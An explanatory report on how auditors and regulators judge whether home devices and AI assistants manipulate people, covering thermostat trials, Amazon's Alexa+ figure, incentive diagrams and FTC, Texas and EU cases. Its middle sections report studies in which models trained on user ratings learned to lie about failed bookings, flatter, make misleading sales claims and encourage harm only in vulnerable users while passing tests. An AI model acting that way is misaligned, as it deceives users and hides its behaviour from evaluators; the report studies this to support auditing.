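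By contrast, *Customer Impact Evaluation for the 2009 Southern California Edison Participating Load Pilot* reports that very few customers noticed any of the 30 occasions when the utility cut back their air conditioning. But only 16 customers answered the survey, and indoor temperatures rarely rose by more than 2°F.

### What people did about it

A thermostat that changes its own setting changes the house, but whether it changes people's behaviour depends on whether they then put up with the new temperature, override it or go out. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) worked with the Canadian thermostat maker Ecobee to measure both the thermostats' changes and people's responses.

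In August 2019, Ecobee randomly invited some of its customers in Ontario to switch on Eco+, a package of features. One of these lets the house warm up between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. on summer weekdays, when electricity is most expensive. Blonz and colleagues analysed 1,319 households with an invitation and 814 without. About 80% of the invited households enrolled in Eco+, but only 367 completed the steps that activated the pricing feature. Some of those took a while to do so, which made the average difference in uptake 0.24. Dividing by it gives the effect of the feature during the expensive hours:

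| Outcome | Effect of the invitation | Effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature setting | +0.40°F | +1.68°F |
| Air conditioner running time per hour | −1.7 minutes | −7.3 minutes |
| Average gap from preferred temperature | +0.05°F | +0.21°F |

The last row shows discomfort, measured as the difference between the house's temperature and the temperature people had normally set in July, only in hours when a sensor detected someone moving. On a similar measure that used the largest gap in each hour, discomfort rose by 0.25°F. These increases are much smaller than the change in the setting, partly because a house takes hours to warm up and many people were out. The increase was concentrated in the third of households that were usually at home during the day.

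People overrode their thermostats during the expensive hours on about 5% of summer days, counting homes with and without the invitation, and doing so cancelled the feature's effect on the setting. There was no sign that people left the house to escape the heat. Of 1,151 Eco+ households, only 76 later turned the savings down to the lowest level, which disables them. The feature therefore changed the conditions people lived in, and most of them did not stop it. They may have been content with the savings or never got round to changing the setting, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

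The households did not know they were part of an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers. However, the invitation covered the whole Eco+ package, and 701 invited households enrolled without activating the pricing feature. If other parts of the package also changed afternoon temperatures, dividing by 0.24 would attribute their effects to the pricing feature. The changes in settings appeared almost entirely in the expensive hours, which suggests that any such error is small.

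A field experiment in California had a very different result. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, studied 1,385 homes whose owners had volunteered for a smart thermostat. A randomly chosen group was offered a free one, and installers fitted it in 73% of those homes. The volunteers who weren't offered one kept their old thermostats. The new thermostat was designed to encourage saving by showing people, when they chose a temperature, how their choice compared with those of similar households.

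Over 18 months, the thermostats reduced electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and increased gas use by an estimated 1.7%. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4% for gas. The experiment is good evidence against the gas prediction but weaker evidence against the electricity prediction, because the margin of error for electricity was about 4% either way, so a saving of 1.3% remains possible.

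Brandon and colleagues think people undid the savings by overriding the scheduled settings. Records from 372 homes show an average of nearly 1.7 overrides a day, and the new settings typically used more energy than the scheduled ones. Homes with efficient settings saved about as much as the engineers had predicted. But those households chose their own settings and may have used less energy for other reasons, so Brandon and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal.

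The two experiments don't establish that Californians override their thermostats many times more often than Canadians do, because they counted overrides differently. Blonz and colleagues counted only changes that increased cooling during six hours of the day, while Brandon and colleagues counted temporary changes at any hour. The first experiment also tested a new feature on a thermostat people already owned, while the second tested a new thermostat. The California result does show that a device can be designed to influence people, and be used every day, without measurably changing the outcome its designers cared about.

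### The Fire TV figure

The increase that Rijo reported for Fire TV comes from an August 2026 announcement, in which Amazon wrote that customers were "picking Alexa's top recommendation for search queries over 40% more" with Alexa+ than with the original Alexa. Rijo points out that Amazon published no starting rate, measurement period or method. Without these, it is hard to tell whether the effect is far larger than any the thermostat trials found, as it sounds.

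Even the meaning of "40% more" is unclear. If it refers to the share of searches that end with the top recommendation, that share could have risen from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%. If it refers to the number of times people picked the top recommendation, the share may have fallen. Amazon also reported that customers have nearly twice as many conversations with Alexa+ on Fire TV. If searches doubled too, 40% more top picks would mean that each search was 30% less likely to end in one.

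Even a real increase in the share would not establish steering. Suppose that on 100 evenings, viewers already know roughly what they want. The original Alexa puts the film they would have watched anyway at the top on 30 evenings, and Alexa+ does so on 42. If viewers pick the top recommendation only when it is that film, the share rises by 40% because Alexa+ predicts their choices better, even though nobody watches anything different.

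Before calling the increase steering, an auditor would need to know:

- **What Amazon counted.** This includes the starting rate, the dates, and whether a pick means opening a film's page or watching the film.
- **Who the customers were.** Before August, Amazon (2026) offered full Alexa+ to Prime members at no extra cost and to others for $19.99 a month. People who used it early may have been more willing to follow its advice than users of the original Alexa.
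- **What else changed.** Amazon also redesigned the Fire TV screens in 2026, which could have made the top recommendation easier to see or select.
- **What people would have watched otherwise.** This requires a random group that kept the original Alexa over the same period, with a record of everything both groups watched.
- **Whether anyone can pay for the top position.** The sponsored entertainment that Amazon Ads sells on Echo Show devices doesn't show that payment affects the top recommendation on Fire TV.

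The August release made the missing comparison harder to make because Amazon automatically upgraded eligible Fire TV customers in the United States. Unless Amazon kept a random group on the original Alexa, an auditor can no longer compare the two versions among similar American viewers at the same time.

Amazon could still test part of the question by swapping the first and second recommendations in a small random share of searches. If viewers kept choosing the title that Alexa+ had ranked highest, even when it appeared second, the quality of the match would explain their choices. If they chose whichever title appeared first, its position would be steering them. Controlled accounts can't replace this test because they show only what Alexa+ recommends, not what viewers choose.

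## Establishing whether the influence was intended

Suppose a trial had shown that the speaker's answers led households to buy the coffee brand. The family would still want to know whether anyone intended this. The designer, who built the software and chose what to train it for, may have wanted it. The operator may also have wanted it, for instance because it had sold the brand a place in the speaker's answers. Or the trained system may have learned to name the brand because doing so led to purchases, without any person choosing that.

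Identifying a designer's aims, an operator's aims and what the system learned in training requires different evidence. A designer's aims appear in documents from before the launch, such as a plan that names the metric a feature has to improve. An operator's aims appear in its contracts with advertisers and its instructions to the model, so design documents that show no intent to steer people don't clear an operator who changed the instructions later. Both kinds of document may omit something the system picked up in training. To find that, an auditor needs to know what training rewarded and how the system behaves when the rewards change.

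### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows how a system's decisions can affect its reward. It has three kinds of node, which Carroll and colleagues describe as the system's decisions, the facts about the world that matter to the outcome, and the reward that training maximises. Arrows show what affects what. For a speaker that earns a reward in training whenever a household buys something, the main line of the diagram is:

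what the speaker says → what the family wants → what the family buys → reward

The state of the old coffee machine is another node, with one arrow to what the family wants and one to what the speaker says, since the family may have mentioned the limescale.

A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. Here the path runs through what the family wants, so the speaker has an incentive to change what the family wants. If the designer had rewarded the speaker for a machine that worked after descaling, the path would run through the machine, and making the family want a new one would earn no reward. If the reward were a thumbs-up from the family, the path would run through their mood, and flattery might earn as much reward as good instructions.

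The period over which training adds up rewards also matters. If a speaker is rewarded only for purchases made in the same conversation, it has no incentive to change the family's tastes for next year. If training counts a whole year of purchases, getting the family used to expensive capsules in January can increase the speaker's total reward. Designers can remove this incentive by penalising influence on users, or hide it from the system by training it as if its answers had no effect on what people want. An auditor with access to the company should ask whether anyone considered either method.

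A diagram like this shows that influencing the family would serve the speaker's objective, but not that the speaker ever learned to do it. The diagram also does not separate honest influence from dishonest influence, because truthfully telling a family that their machine is beyond repair also leads to a purchase. Drawing the diagram takes judgement, since it is not obvious whether "what the family wants" and "what the family believes about coffee machines" are one node or two, and the answer can change which incentives appear.

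### The counterfactual test

To find out whether a system acts on its incentive, one can ask whether it would still act the same way if the act could not affect the outcome. This idea follows from Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, which Carroll and colleagues discuss. Under that definition, something is an agent if it would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

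In a hypothetical test of the speaker, the company trains several copies of its model from the same starting point. One copy trains normally, so naming the brand can increase purchases and therefore the reward. For another, the company shuffles purchases among simulated households, so rewards are just as frequent but don't depend on the copy's answers. A third receives rewards only when a household buys a rival brand. The company then asks every copy how to descale a coffee machine.

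| How the copy was trained | Answers naming the brand | Answers naming the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Answers can raise purchases | 60% | 10% |
| Answers cannot affect purchases | 25% | 10% |
| Only purchases of the rival earn a reward | 20% | 45% |

About 35 of the 60 percentage points depend on the answer's effect on purchases. The other 25 come from something else, perhaps the descaling manual. The third copy strengthens the case, because its recommendations shifted to a different brand when the reward did. If all three copies had named the original brand 60% of the time, the auditor would look for a fixed rule, such as a paid placement, and check the operator's contracts. The company should train several copies of each kind, because even identical training can produce somewhat different models.

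Testing the finished speaker in a home where nobody can buy anything is not a reliable way to tell whether the influence was intended. A speaker that learned to name the brand because doing so sold machines may go on naming it there out of something like habit, so the test can miss an aim that shaped its training. The test can also find an aim that isn't there, since the speaker may stop naming the brand only because the designer wrote a rule that turns off product suggestions when an account has no payment card.

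Meta's engineers ran something close to the proper test, though on emojis, while training the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). They removed every emoji from the replies before the scoring model saw them, so an emoji could no longer raise a reply's score directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The engineers concluded that the model was imitating earlier messages in the conversations. Someone who saw only the rise could easily have decided that the chatbot had learned to use emojis to please people.

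Outsiders can rarely retrain a company's model, so they have to watch for signs that the device is adapting, such as the shifting Friday offer. Even when an offer shifts, an employee rather than the device may have changed the schedule.

### Objections to speaking of intent in software

One objection is that the test is too easy to pass. A program that tries two colours for a "buy" button and keeps the one that sells more would pass, because it would change its choice if colours stopped affecting sales. Few people would say it planned anything. The test detects behaviour that depends on its consequences, which is less than most people mean by intent.

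Stricter definitions of intent are harder to apply. Under Ashton's definition, which Carroll and colleagues summarise, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. An auditor can check whether the system had alternatives and perhaps whether it benefits. Checking foresight requires knowing how the system represents the world, and no one can simply read that from a language model.

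Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it doesn't settle whether the influence was intended. A model could give a respectable reason for a harmful act or a sinister one for an accident.

The other worry is that a company could deflect blame by saying "The algorithm decided to do it." Carroll and colleagues insist that designers stay responsible for the safety of what they build, even when it behaves unpredictably. Some definitions of manipulation avoid the difficulty of establishing intent. Kenton and colleagues leave intent out of theirs, and the philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. An auditor can avoid most of the dispute by making the testable claim that the speaker learned to name the brand because this raised purchases.

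### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known demonstration that a model can learn to manipulate without instructions, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took small language models that had already had safety training and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with no explicit reward for deception.

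In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about things like drug use or violence, and the chatbot encouraged those who rated encouragement highly.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% proper advice. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training. An auditor who used only test accounts of confident, independent customers would also have found nothing wrong.

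The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the model switched to a different deception. It stopped lying about the ticket and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

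When Williams and colleagues gave a trained therapy model a private space to reason, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Sometimes it also wrote about manipulating the user for that purpose. They considered whether this was evidence of intent but drew no firm conclusion, because the training seemed to have distorted the reasoning to fit whatever had earned high ratings.

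These experiments had no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They admit that the feedback in one setting was unrealistic. The results therefore show that manipulation can arise from an innocent-looking reward, but not how often it does in products.

Later work came closer to the case of a speaker rewarded for sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write pairs of sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's catalogue. Simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred from each pair, and the researchers trained each model on the winning pitches. They report that the models began making misleading claims even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

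| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches misrepresenting the product, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and customers' reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and customers' reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but from a very low level. The largest increase was about five more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products. That increase occurred in the model whose sales hardly improved, so false claims may not explain the sales gains. The study's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales gain did carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520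 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou therefore provide good evidence that such training can increase sales, and weaker evidence that it makes a seller much less honest.

Real products have shown the same pressure. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system that Han and colleagues trained to get positive reactions from live users. It got more of them, but the training also pushed it towards reward hacking, or raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and compliments are common. A model trained directly on those ratings would learn to flatter. The team therefore used the ratings only to help select examples.

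OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train an April 2025 update of ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company thought the ratings had probably contributed, but the update included other changes, including to the model's memory of users, so the episode can't show how much was due to the ratings.

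### What to look for inside a company

If a system can learn by itself to manipulate people, harmful behaviour alone doesn't show what its makers wanted. Four kinds of record are more informative, though usually only employees, investigators or a court can obtain them.

The most useful evidence of intent is often the metric on which the company tested the feature. Meta's engineers say openly that their goal was to increase the breadth and depth of users' engagement, and they compared each new model with its predecessor in a seven-day randomised test. Seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement, the best by 19.4% in depth. This is strong evidence that Meta meant to change how much people chatted, but not that it wanted to deceive them. The decision about thumbs-up ratings counts somewhat against that reading. The auditor should look for the metric that decided whether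 the feature launched, which may differ from the one in a press release. Amazon's figure for Fire TV, for instance, shows what the company chose to advertise, which needn't be what it trained Alexa+ to increase.

The operator's instructions to the model are better evidence of the methods the operator intended. An instruction to promote a voucher shows the operator's goal, and an instruction to hide that goal from customers also shows that the operator intended concealment. The goal alone doesn't prove that the operator wanted manipulation, because models sometimes use manipulative tactics without being told to, as one did in the policy conversations of *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

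Internal warnings can show what a company knew and when. Before the ChatGPT update, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no specific test for it before launch. OpenAI released the update because its other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. This suggests poor judgement, which the company admits, more than a plan to flatter people. A memo recording a measured rise in flattery would have been stronger evidence of intent.

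The last thing to establish is whether the company kept the feature once it knew of the harm. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. A company that wanted the effect would be unlikely to act so fast unless publicity forced it to. The account is OpenAI's own, but it is more credible because it includes a decision that embarrasses the company. If a firm keeps a feature for a year after learning from its own figures that the feature misleads people, it has at least accepted the effect, whatever it intended at launch.

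### The "Active Listening" case

Sometimes a company announces that it does what people fear, which seems to make an investigation unnecessary. In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster that also sells marketing services, began offering small businesses a product called Active Listening. The company said on its website that it could identify buyers from casual conversations in real time, and added, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Businesses could claim a territory with a radius of 10 or 20 miles.

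The claim became public in December 2023 through 404 Media's *Marketing Company Claims That It Actually Is Listening to Your Phone*. Techdirt's *Cox Caught Again Bragging It Spies On Users With Embedded Device Microphones* (2024) recounts that Cox deleted the web pages and said its businesses did not listen to any conversations and had access only to an anonymised data set from another company. In August 2024, 404 Media's *Here’s the Pitch Deck for ‘Active Listening’ Ad Targeting* included a leaked sales presentation that named Facebook, Google, Amazon and Bing as partners. Google removed Cox from its advertising partner programme after reporters asked about the presentation.

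Many readers took the presentation as confirmation that their devices were listening. Pixel Envy's *Here’s the Pitch Deck for CMG’s ‘Active Listening’ Ad Targeting* offered the simpler explanation that Cox was lying to its customers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came to much the same view of the product, alleging in May 2026 that Active Listening had used no voice data. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, Cox was reselling lists of email addresses from data brokers at a large markup. The brokers presumed that the people on the lists had certain interests. Those people lived all over the country, and only a fraction were near the business that had paid for a local audience.

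Two marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, worked with Cox on the service. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, MindSift supplied the service for Cox to sell under Cox's name, along with sales language and ready-made replies to doubtful customers. One reply was that voice-related behaviour made up 40% to 50% of the data the platform took in. Cox's staff also listed Alexa, Google and Samsung among 570 data sources. These details made the claim sound better supported, but they came from the companies selling the service.

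When customers asked whether this was legal, the sellers answered that consumers had opted in by accepting the terms of their apps and devices. The FTC disagreed, saying that clicking through mandatory terms of use is not opt-in consent to something as invasive as using voice data from inside people's homes. If Active Listening had worked as advertised, it would have broken the law that the agency enforces against unfair and deceptive practices.

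The three companies agreed to pay $930,000, of which Cox owed $880,000 and the two partners $25,000 each. The money is for the businesses that bought the service. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved the final orders 2–0 and the agency issued them on 26 August 2026. For 20 years the companies must not misrepresent their marketing services, their use of voice data, people's consent to it or how precisely they can target an area. They must also keep any evidence that contradicts their claims, which would be useful to an auditor, for five years after they last make those claims.

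None of the companies admitted the allegations, and no court tested them. But the agency had investigated, and the only published support for the listening claim was the sellers' own word. Cox said that its local marketing team had relied on a vendor's materials, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). That may be true of the people who wrote the website, but it is harder to accept as a full explanation because the complaint dates the sales presentations from 2023 to mid-2024, so some of them probably followed Cox's public denial. On either account, the companies misled advertisers and did not listen to households.

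A seller's boast about a capability is good evidence only if a seller who had the capability would be much more likely to make the boast than one who didn't. Here both would have had the same reason to make it, because advertisers would pay for the promise. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that is harder to produce without the capability, such as a sample of the voice data, the name of the company that recorded it, and matching traffic from a device. Even the buyers of Active Listening could have checked where the people on their lists lived.

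The case shows only that this service apparently did not listen for advertisers, and other devices might. It also suggests another way the coffee family could have seen an advertisement for the brand soon after their dinner. A broker might already have been selling the father's email address on a list of people likely to buy kitchen appliances.

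## What regulators and courts accept as proof of manipulation

If the coffee family took their complaint to a regulator, they probably wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate them. Few laws make manipulation itself an offence. The relevant laws mostly prohibit something easier to prove, such as a misleading screen, a charge the customer didn't approve or a design that impairs people's choices. Evidence of intent still helps because it makes the rest of a case more believable, and under some laws the size of the penalty depends on what the company knew.

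Most of the well-known cases about household technology ended in settlements. In a settlement, the company agrees to pay or to change its product, usually without admitting anything, and no court decides whether the accusations were true. In a judgment, a court decides a disputed question after hearing both sides. A regulator's complaint gives only the regulator's account, even when it quotes the company's own emails.

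### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that any customer was misled. If a smart speaker called a coffee machine "the one most people buy" only because the maker had paid for that claim, the sentence would be most of the evidence.

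Congress wrote a different test for unfairness into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The test doesn't require deception. A small loss can be substantial if it affects enough people.

In the contested case *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted customers' failure to use a service as evidence of deception. The company had posted cheques, usually for $3.50, to small businesses and individuals. Small print on the back said that cashing the cheque was an agreement to pay monthly for internet access. About 225,000 recipients cashed one, but fewer than 1% of them ever used the service, which the court took as a sign that most didn't know they had bought anything. The court upheld a ruling against the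 company even though the small print was accurate.

### State definitions of dark patterns

Several states define dark patterns by their effect. California's privacy law covers an interface designed or manipulated with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", decision-making or choice. Colorado, Connecticut and Texas have similar definitions. Consent that a company obtains through such an interface doesn't count.

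Under California's regulations, a company's intent is a factor in deciding whether an interface is a dark pattern, but it is not decisive. If a company learns that its interface impairs users' choices and leaves it unchanged, the interface may be a dark pattern even if nobody planned that effect. This rule could apply to a television whose software chose its consent screen by testing several versions.

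In March 2025 California's privacy agency announced a $632,500 fine for the car maker Honda, partly because its website needed two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to accept them. Anyone could have collected this evidence by counting clicks, and the agency did not need to measure how many visitors would have refused if refusing had been as easy. Honda agreed to the order, so no court tested the reasoning. These state definitions mostly govern consent to the use of personal data, so they would help with a television's tracking prompt more than with a speaker that recommends a coffee machine.

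### Devices that did not do what their makers said

In 2017 the FTC and the state of New Jersey accused the television maker Vizio of collecting viewing data, second by second, from 11 million sets. Vizio called the setting that controlled the collection "Smart Interactivity" and described it as enabling programme offers and suggestions. The first on-screen notice some owners saw didn't mention viewing data and vanished after a minute. As evidence, the regulators compared this wording with what the software did. Vizio settled for $2.2 million.

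The FTC's complaint against Vizio called the tracking both deceptive and unfair. Maureen Ohlhausen, who then led the agency, supported the deception claim but doubted that sharing viewing data caused the "substantial injury" that unfairness requires. Because Vizio settled, no court decided the question. A household that objects to tracking therefore has a better argument if the television's menus were misleading than if they were honest.

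The 2023 case about Alexa and children also depended on a company's promises. The US government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, in violation of the children's online privacy rule, and that it told parents they could delete recordings but kept some of the transcripts. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The evidence was Amazon's written assurances and the contents of its databases, and the case did not concern anything Alexa said to a child.

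### Purchases by accident

The FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, is the clearest example of a design that caused actions people did not intend. In December 2022 the agency alleged that a confusing button layout let players buy items with a single press, and that players were charged while trying to wake the game from sleep, while a screen was loading, or while trying to preview an item. The agency treated the charges as unfair, so it didn't need to show that a false statement had misled anyone.

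According to the complaint, Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, and its own employees had raised the problem. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds without admitting the allegations. An accidental button press is an unusual kind of steering because it doesn't change the player's opinion of the item. It is also easier to prove than persuasion, because a player trying to wake the console clearly had not decided to buy anything.

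In 2016 a federal judge ruled, without a trial, that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for purchases their children made inside apps, which for some time had not asked for a password. The FTC's evidence included customers' complaints and an internal message describing the situation as "near house on fire". The judge ruled against Amazon because parents had not consented to the charges, and the FTC did not have to prove that Amazon wanted children to spend their parents' money.

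### Amazon Prime

In the largest case, the FTC sued Amazon over its Prime subscription under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA covers offers in which silence counts as agreement to pay, such as a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before obtaining billing information, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel.

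The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes a page that shoppers could not avoid before checkout. A large orange button with words such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled them in Prime. To decline, they had to find a much less noticeable link, one version of which read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. Canceling on a computer took at least six clicks over four pages with fifteen options, through a process Amazon had named "Iliad" after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Canceling on a phone took eight pages. A household that joined through a Fire TV could not cancel there and had to use a computer or phone.

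The complaint supports these descriptions with internal documents. Amazon judged its Prime department by the number of subscribers and the cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented. At a June 2019 meeting, an executive allegedly told staff to fix accidental sign-ups only if they could do so without losing subscribers. A memo rejected "clarifying" the enrolment process because of the "shock" to business performance. Together, these documents suggest the company knew of the effect and decided to keep it.

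Some of the quotations are hard to interpret without their context. A draft memo from late 2020 mentions techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". This may be an admission, but the phrase is also close to a textbook definition of a dark pattern, and an employee might have written it to explain the term to colleagues. The FTC chose the excerpts, and no jury reached a verdict in the case.

Between November 2018 and February 2019, Amazon also asked customers why they were cancelling Prime, and some answered that they had not meant to sign up. The percentage is redacted in the public complaint. The survey missed people who still hadn't noticed that they were paying, but in 2020 Amazon estimated how many subscribers were "unaware" of their membership. It also knew how many people started to cancel, failed to finish, and then used no Prime service for 30 days. This last number is especially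 useful because, if the reminder of Prime's benefits had changed these people's minds, many of them would presumably have used one.

### What the judge decided about Prime

In May 2024 Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the case. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), he found it plausible that a reasonable shopper could miss the small print and think that the orange button was the only way to check out, or that it was only about delivery speed. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the decision established what would count as a violation but not whether one had happened.

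In the more important ruling, on 17 September 2025, Chun decided before trial that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing information before it disclosed all of Prime's terms. The FTC had presented images of Amazon's own pages, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules*. Amazon replied that it disclosed the terms when it obtained consent to use the payment details. Courthouse News reports that Chun found that this argument conflicted with the law's wording and concluded that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on the point.

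The order of the pages was enough for this ruling, which required no evidence of what Amazon intended or what any shopper believed. A jury still had to decide whether cancelling was simple. The trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1.5 billion was for customers and $1 billion was a civil penalty. A company can violate ROSCA without knowing it, but the FTC can obtain a civil penalty only if the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was unlawful. Amazon's internal documents therefore mattered most for the penalty.

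The FTC announced that the evidence had shown "sophisticated subscription traps" and estimated that 35 million consumers were affected. Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). In the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025), the defendants neither admit nor deny the allegations, apart from a few points stated in the order. The order also repeats the September ruling, in which a judge found that Amazon disclosed Prime's terms too late. No court has found that Amazon tricked millions of people.

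EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) points out that consumer groups in Norway, the United States and elsewhere had documented the design more than four years before the settlement. These groups could see the screens as well as the FTC could, but they had no power to make Amazon hand over its memos and surveys.

### Texas and the television makers

On 15 December 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over automatic content recognition, software that identifies what is on a television's screen. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the suits allege that the companies violated the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act by failing to disclose their data collection adequately and by obtaining consent in a misleading way.

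Texas also alleges intent in its complaint against Sony, calling the tracking "deliberate" rather than "a glitch or side effect", according to MediaPost's *Texas Sues Smart TV Companies Over Privacy*. The state doesn't need to prove intent for every claim, because the act prohibits misleading practices in general. But the act's provision on withholding information from buyers applies only if the seller withheld it to induce a purchase.

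The first rulings conflicted. Digital Policy Alert's *District Court granted temporary restraining order prohibiting Hisense from collecting data* records that a judge in Comal County temporarily stopped Hisense from collecting data on 17 December 2025. Two days later, judges in other counties refused similar orders against LG and TCL, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton's Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025). Another judge granted an order against Samsung on 5 January 2026, but the court cancelled it the next day, according to a correction by Android Authority. Judges rule on emergency orders before hearing the full evidence, so none of these rulings shows whether a television deceived its owner.

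Samsung settled on 26 February. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026) reports that it agreed to show clear consent screens and to collect viewing data only with informed consent. Samsung maintained that its customers could already control their privacy and said it hoped the new wording would give them "additional reassurance", according to FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*.

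Texas dropped its claims against LG on 23 December, four days after losing its request for an emergency order, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025). In May 2026, however, KSST Radio's *Attorney General Paxton Secures Privacy Agreement With LG* (2026) reported a settlement on terms much like Samsung's. Lon.TV, a technology blog, notes that the settlement does not cover LG's computer monitors, some of which also receive advertising software.

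The suits against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending when LG settled, according to the National Law Review. Sony also faces a proposed class action in California. Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection* reports that a federal judge there dismissed more than a dozen wiretapping and privacy claims because the customers hadn't described the violations in enough detail, but let two others continue. An owner therefore has to show what the set-up screens said and which legal duty the company broke, as well as proving that the television sends viewing data.

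### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a law that prohibits manipulation by AI directly. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A violation has four parts:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It does so "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
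- This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to find a plan to manipulate people. The Act's introductory recitals explain that the company need not have intended the harm, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 interpret the prohibition as covering a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody wanted it to. The chatbot that learned to encourage only its most gullible users could therefore fall under the article.

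Proving the objective is not enough either, because under the article's wording the technique must also change a decision. A holdout or a randomised trial tests whether it does. An internal plan to push a coffee brand would not be sufficient proof if customers ignored the speaker's suggestions.

Most household complaints would struggle to show significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A family that spends £80 on a coffee machine it likes has not suffered significant harm, but a confused widower whose assistant gradually talks him out of his savings might well have.

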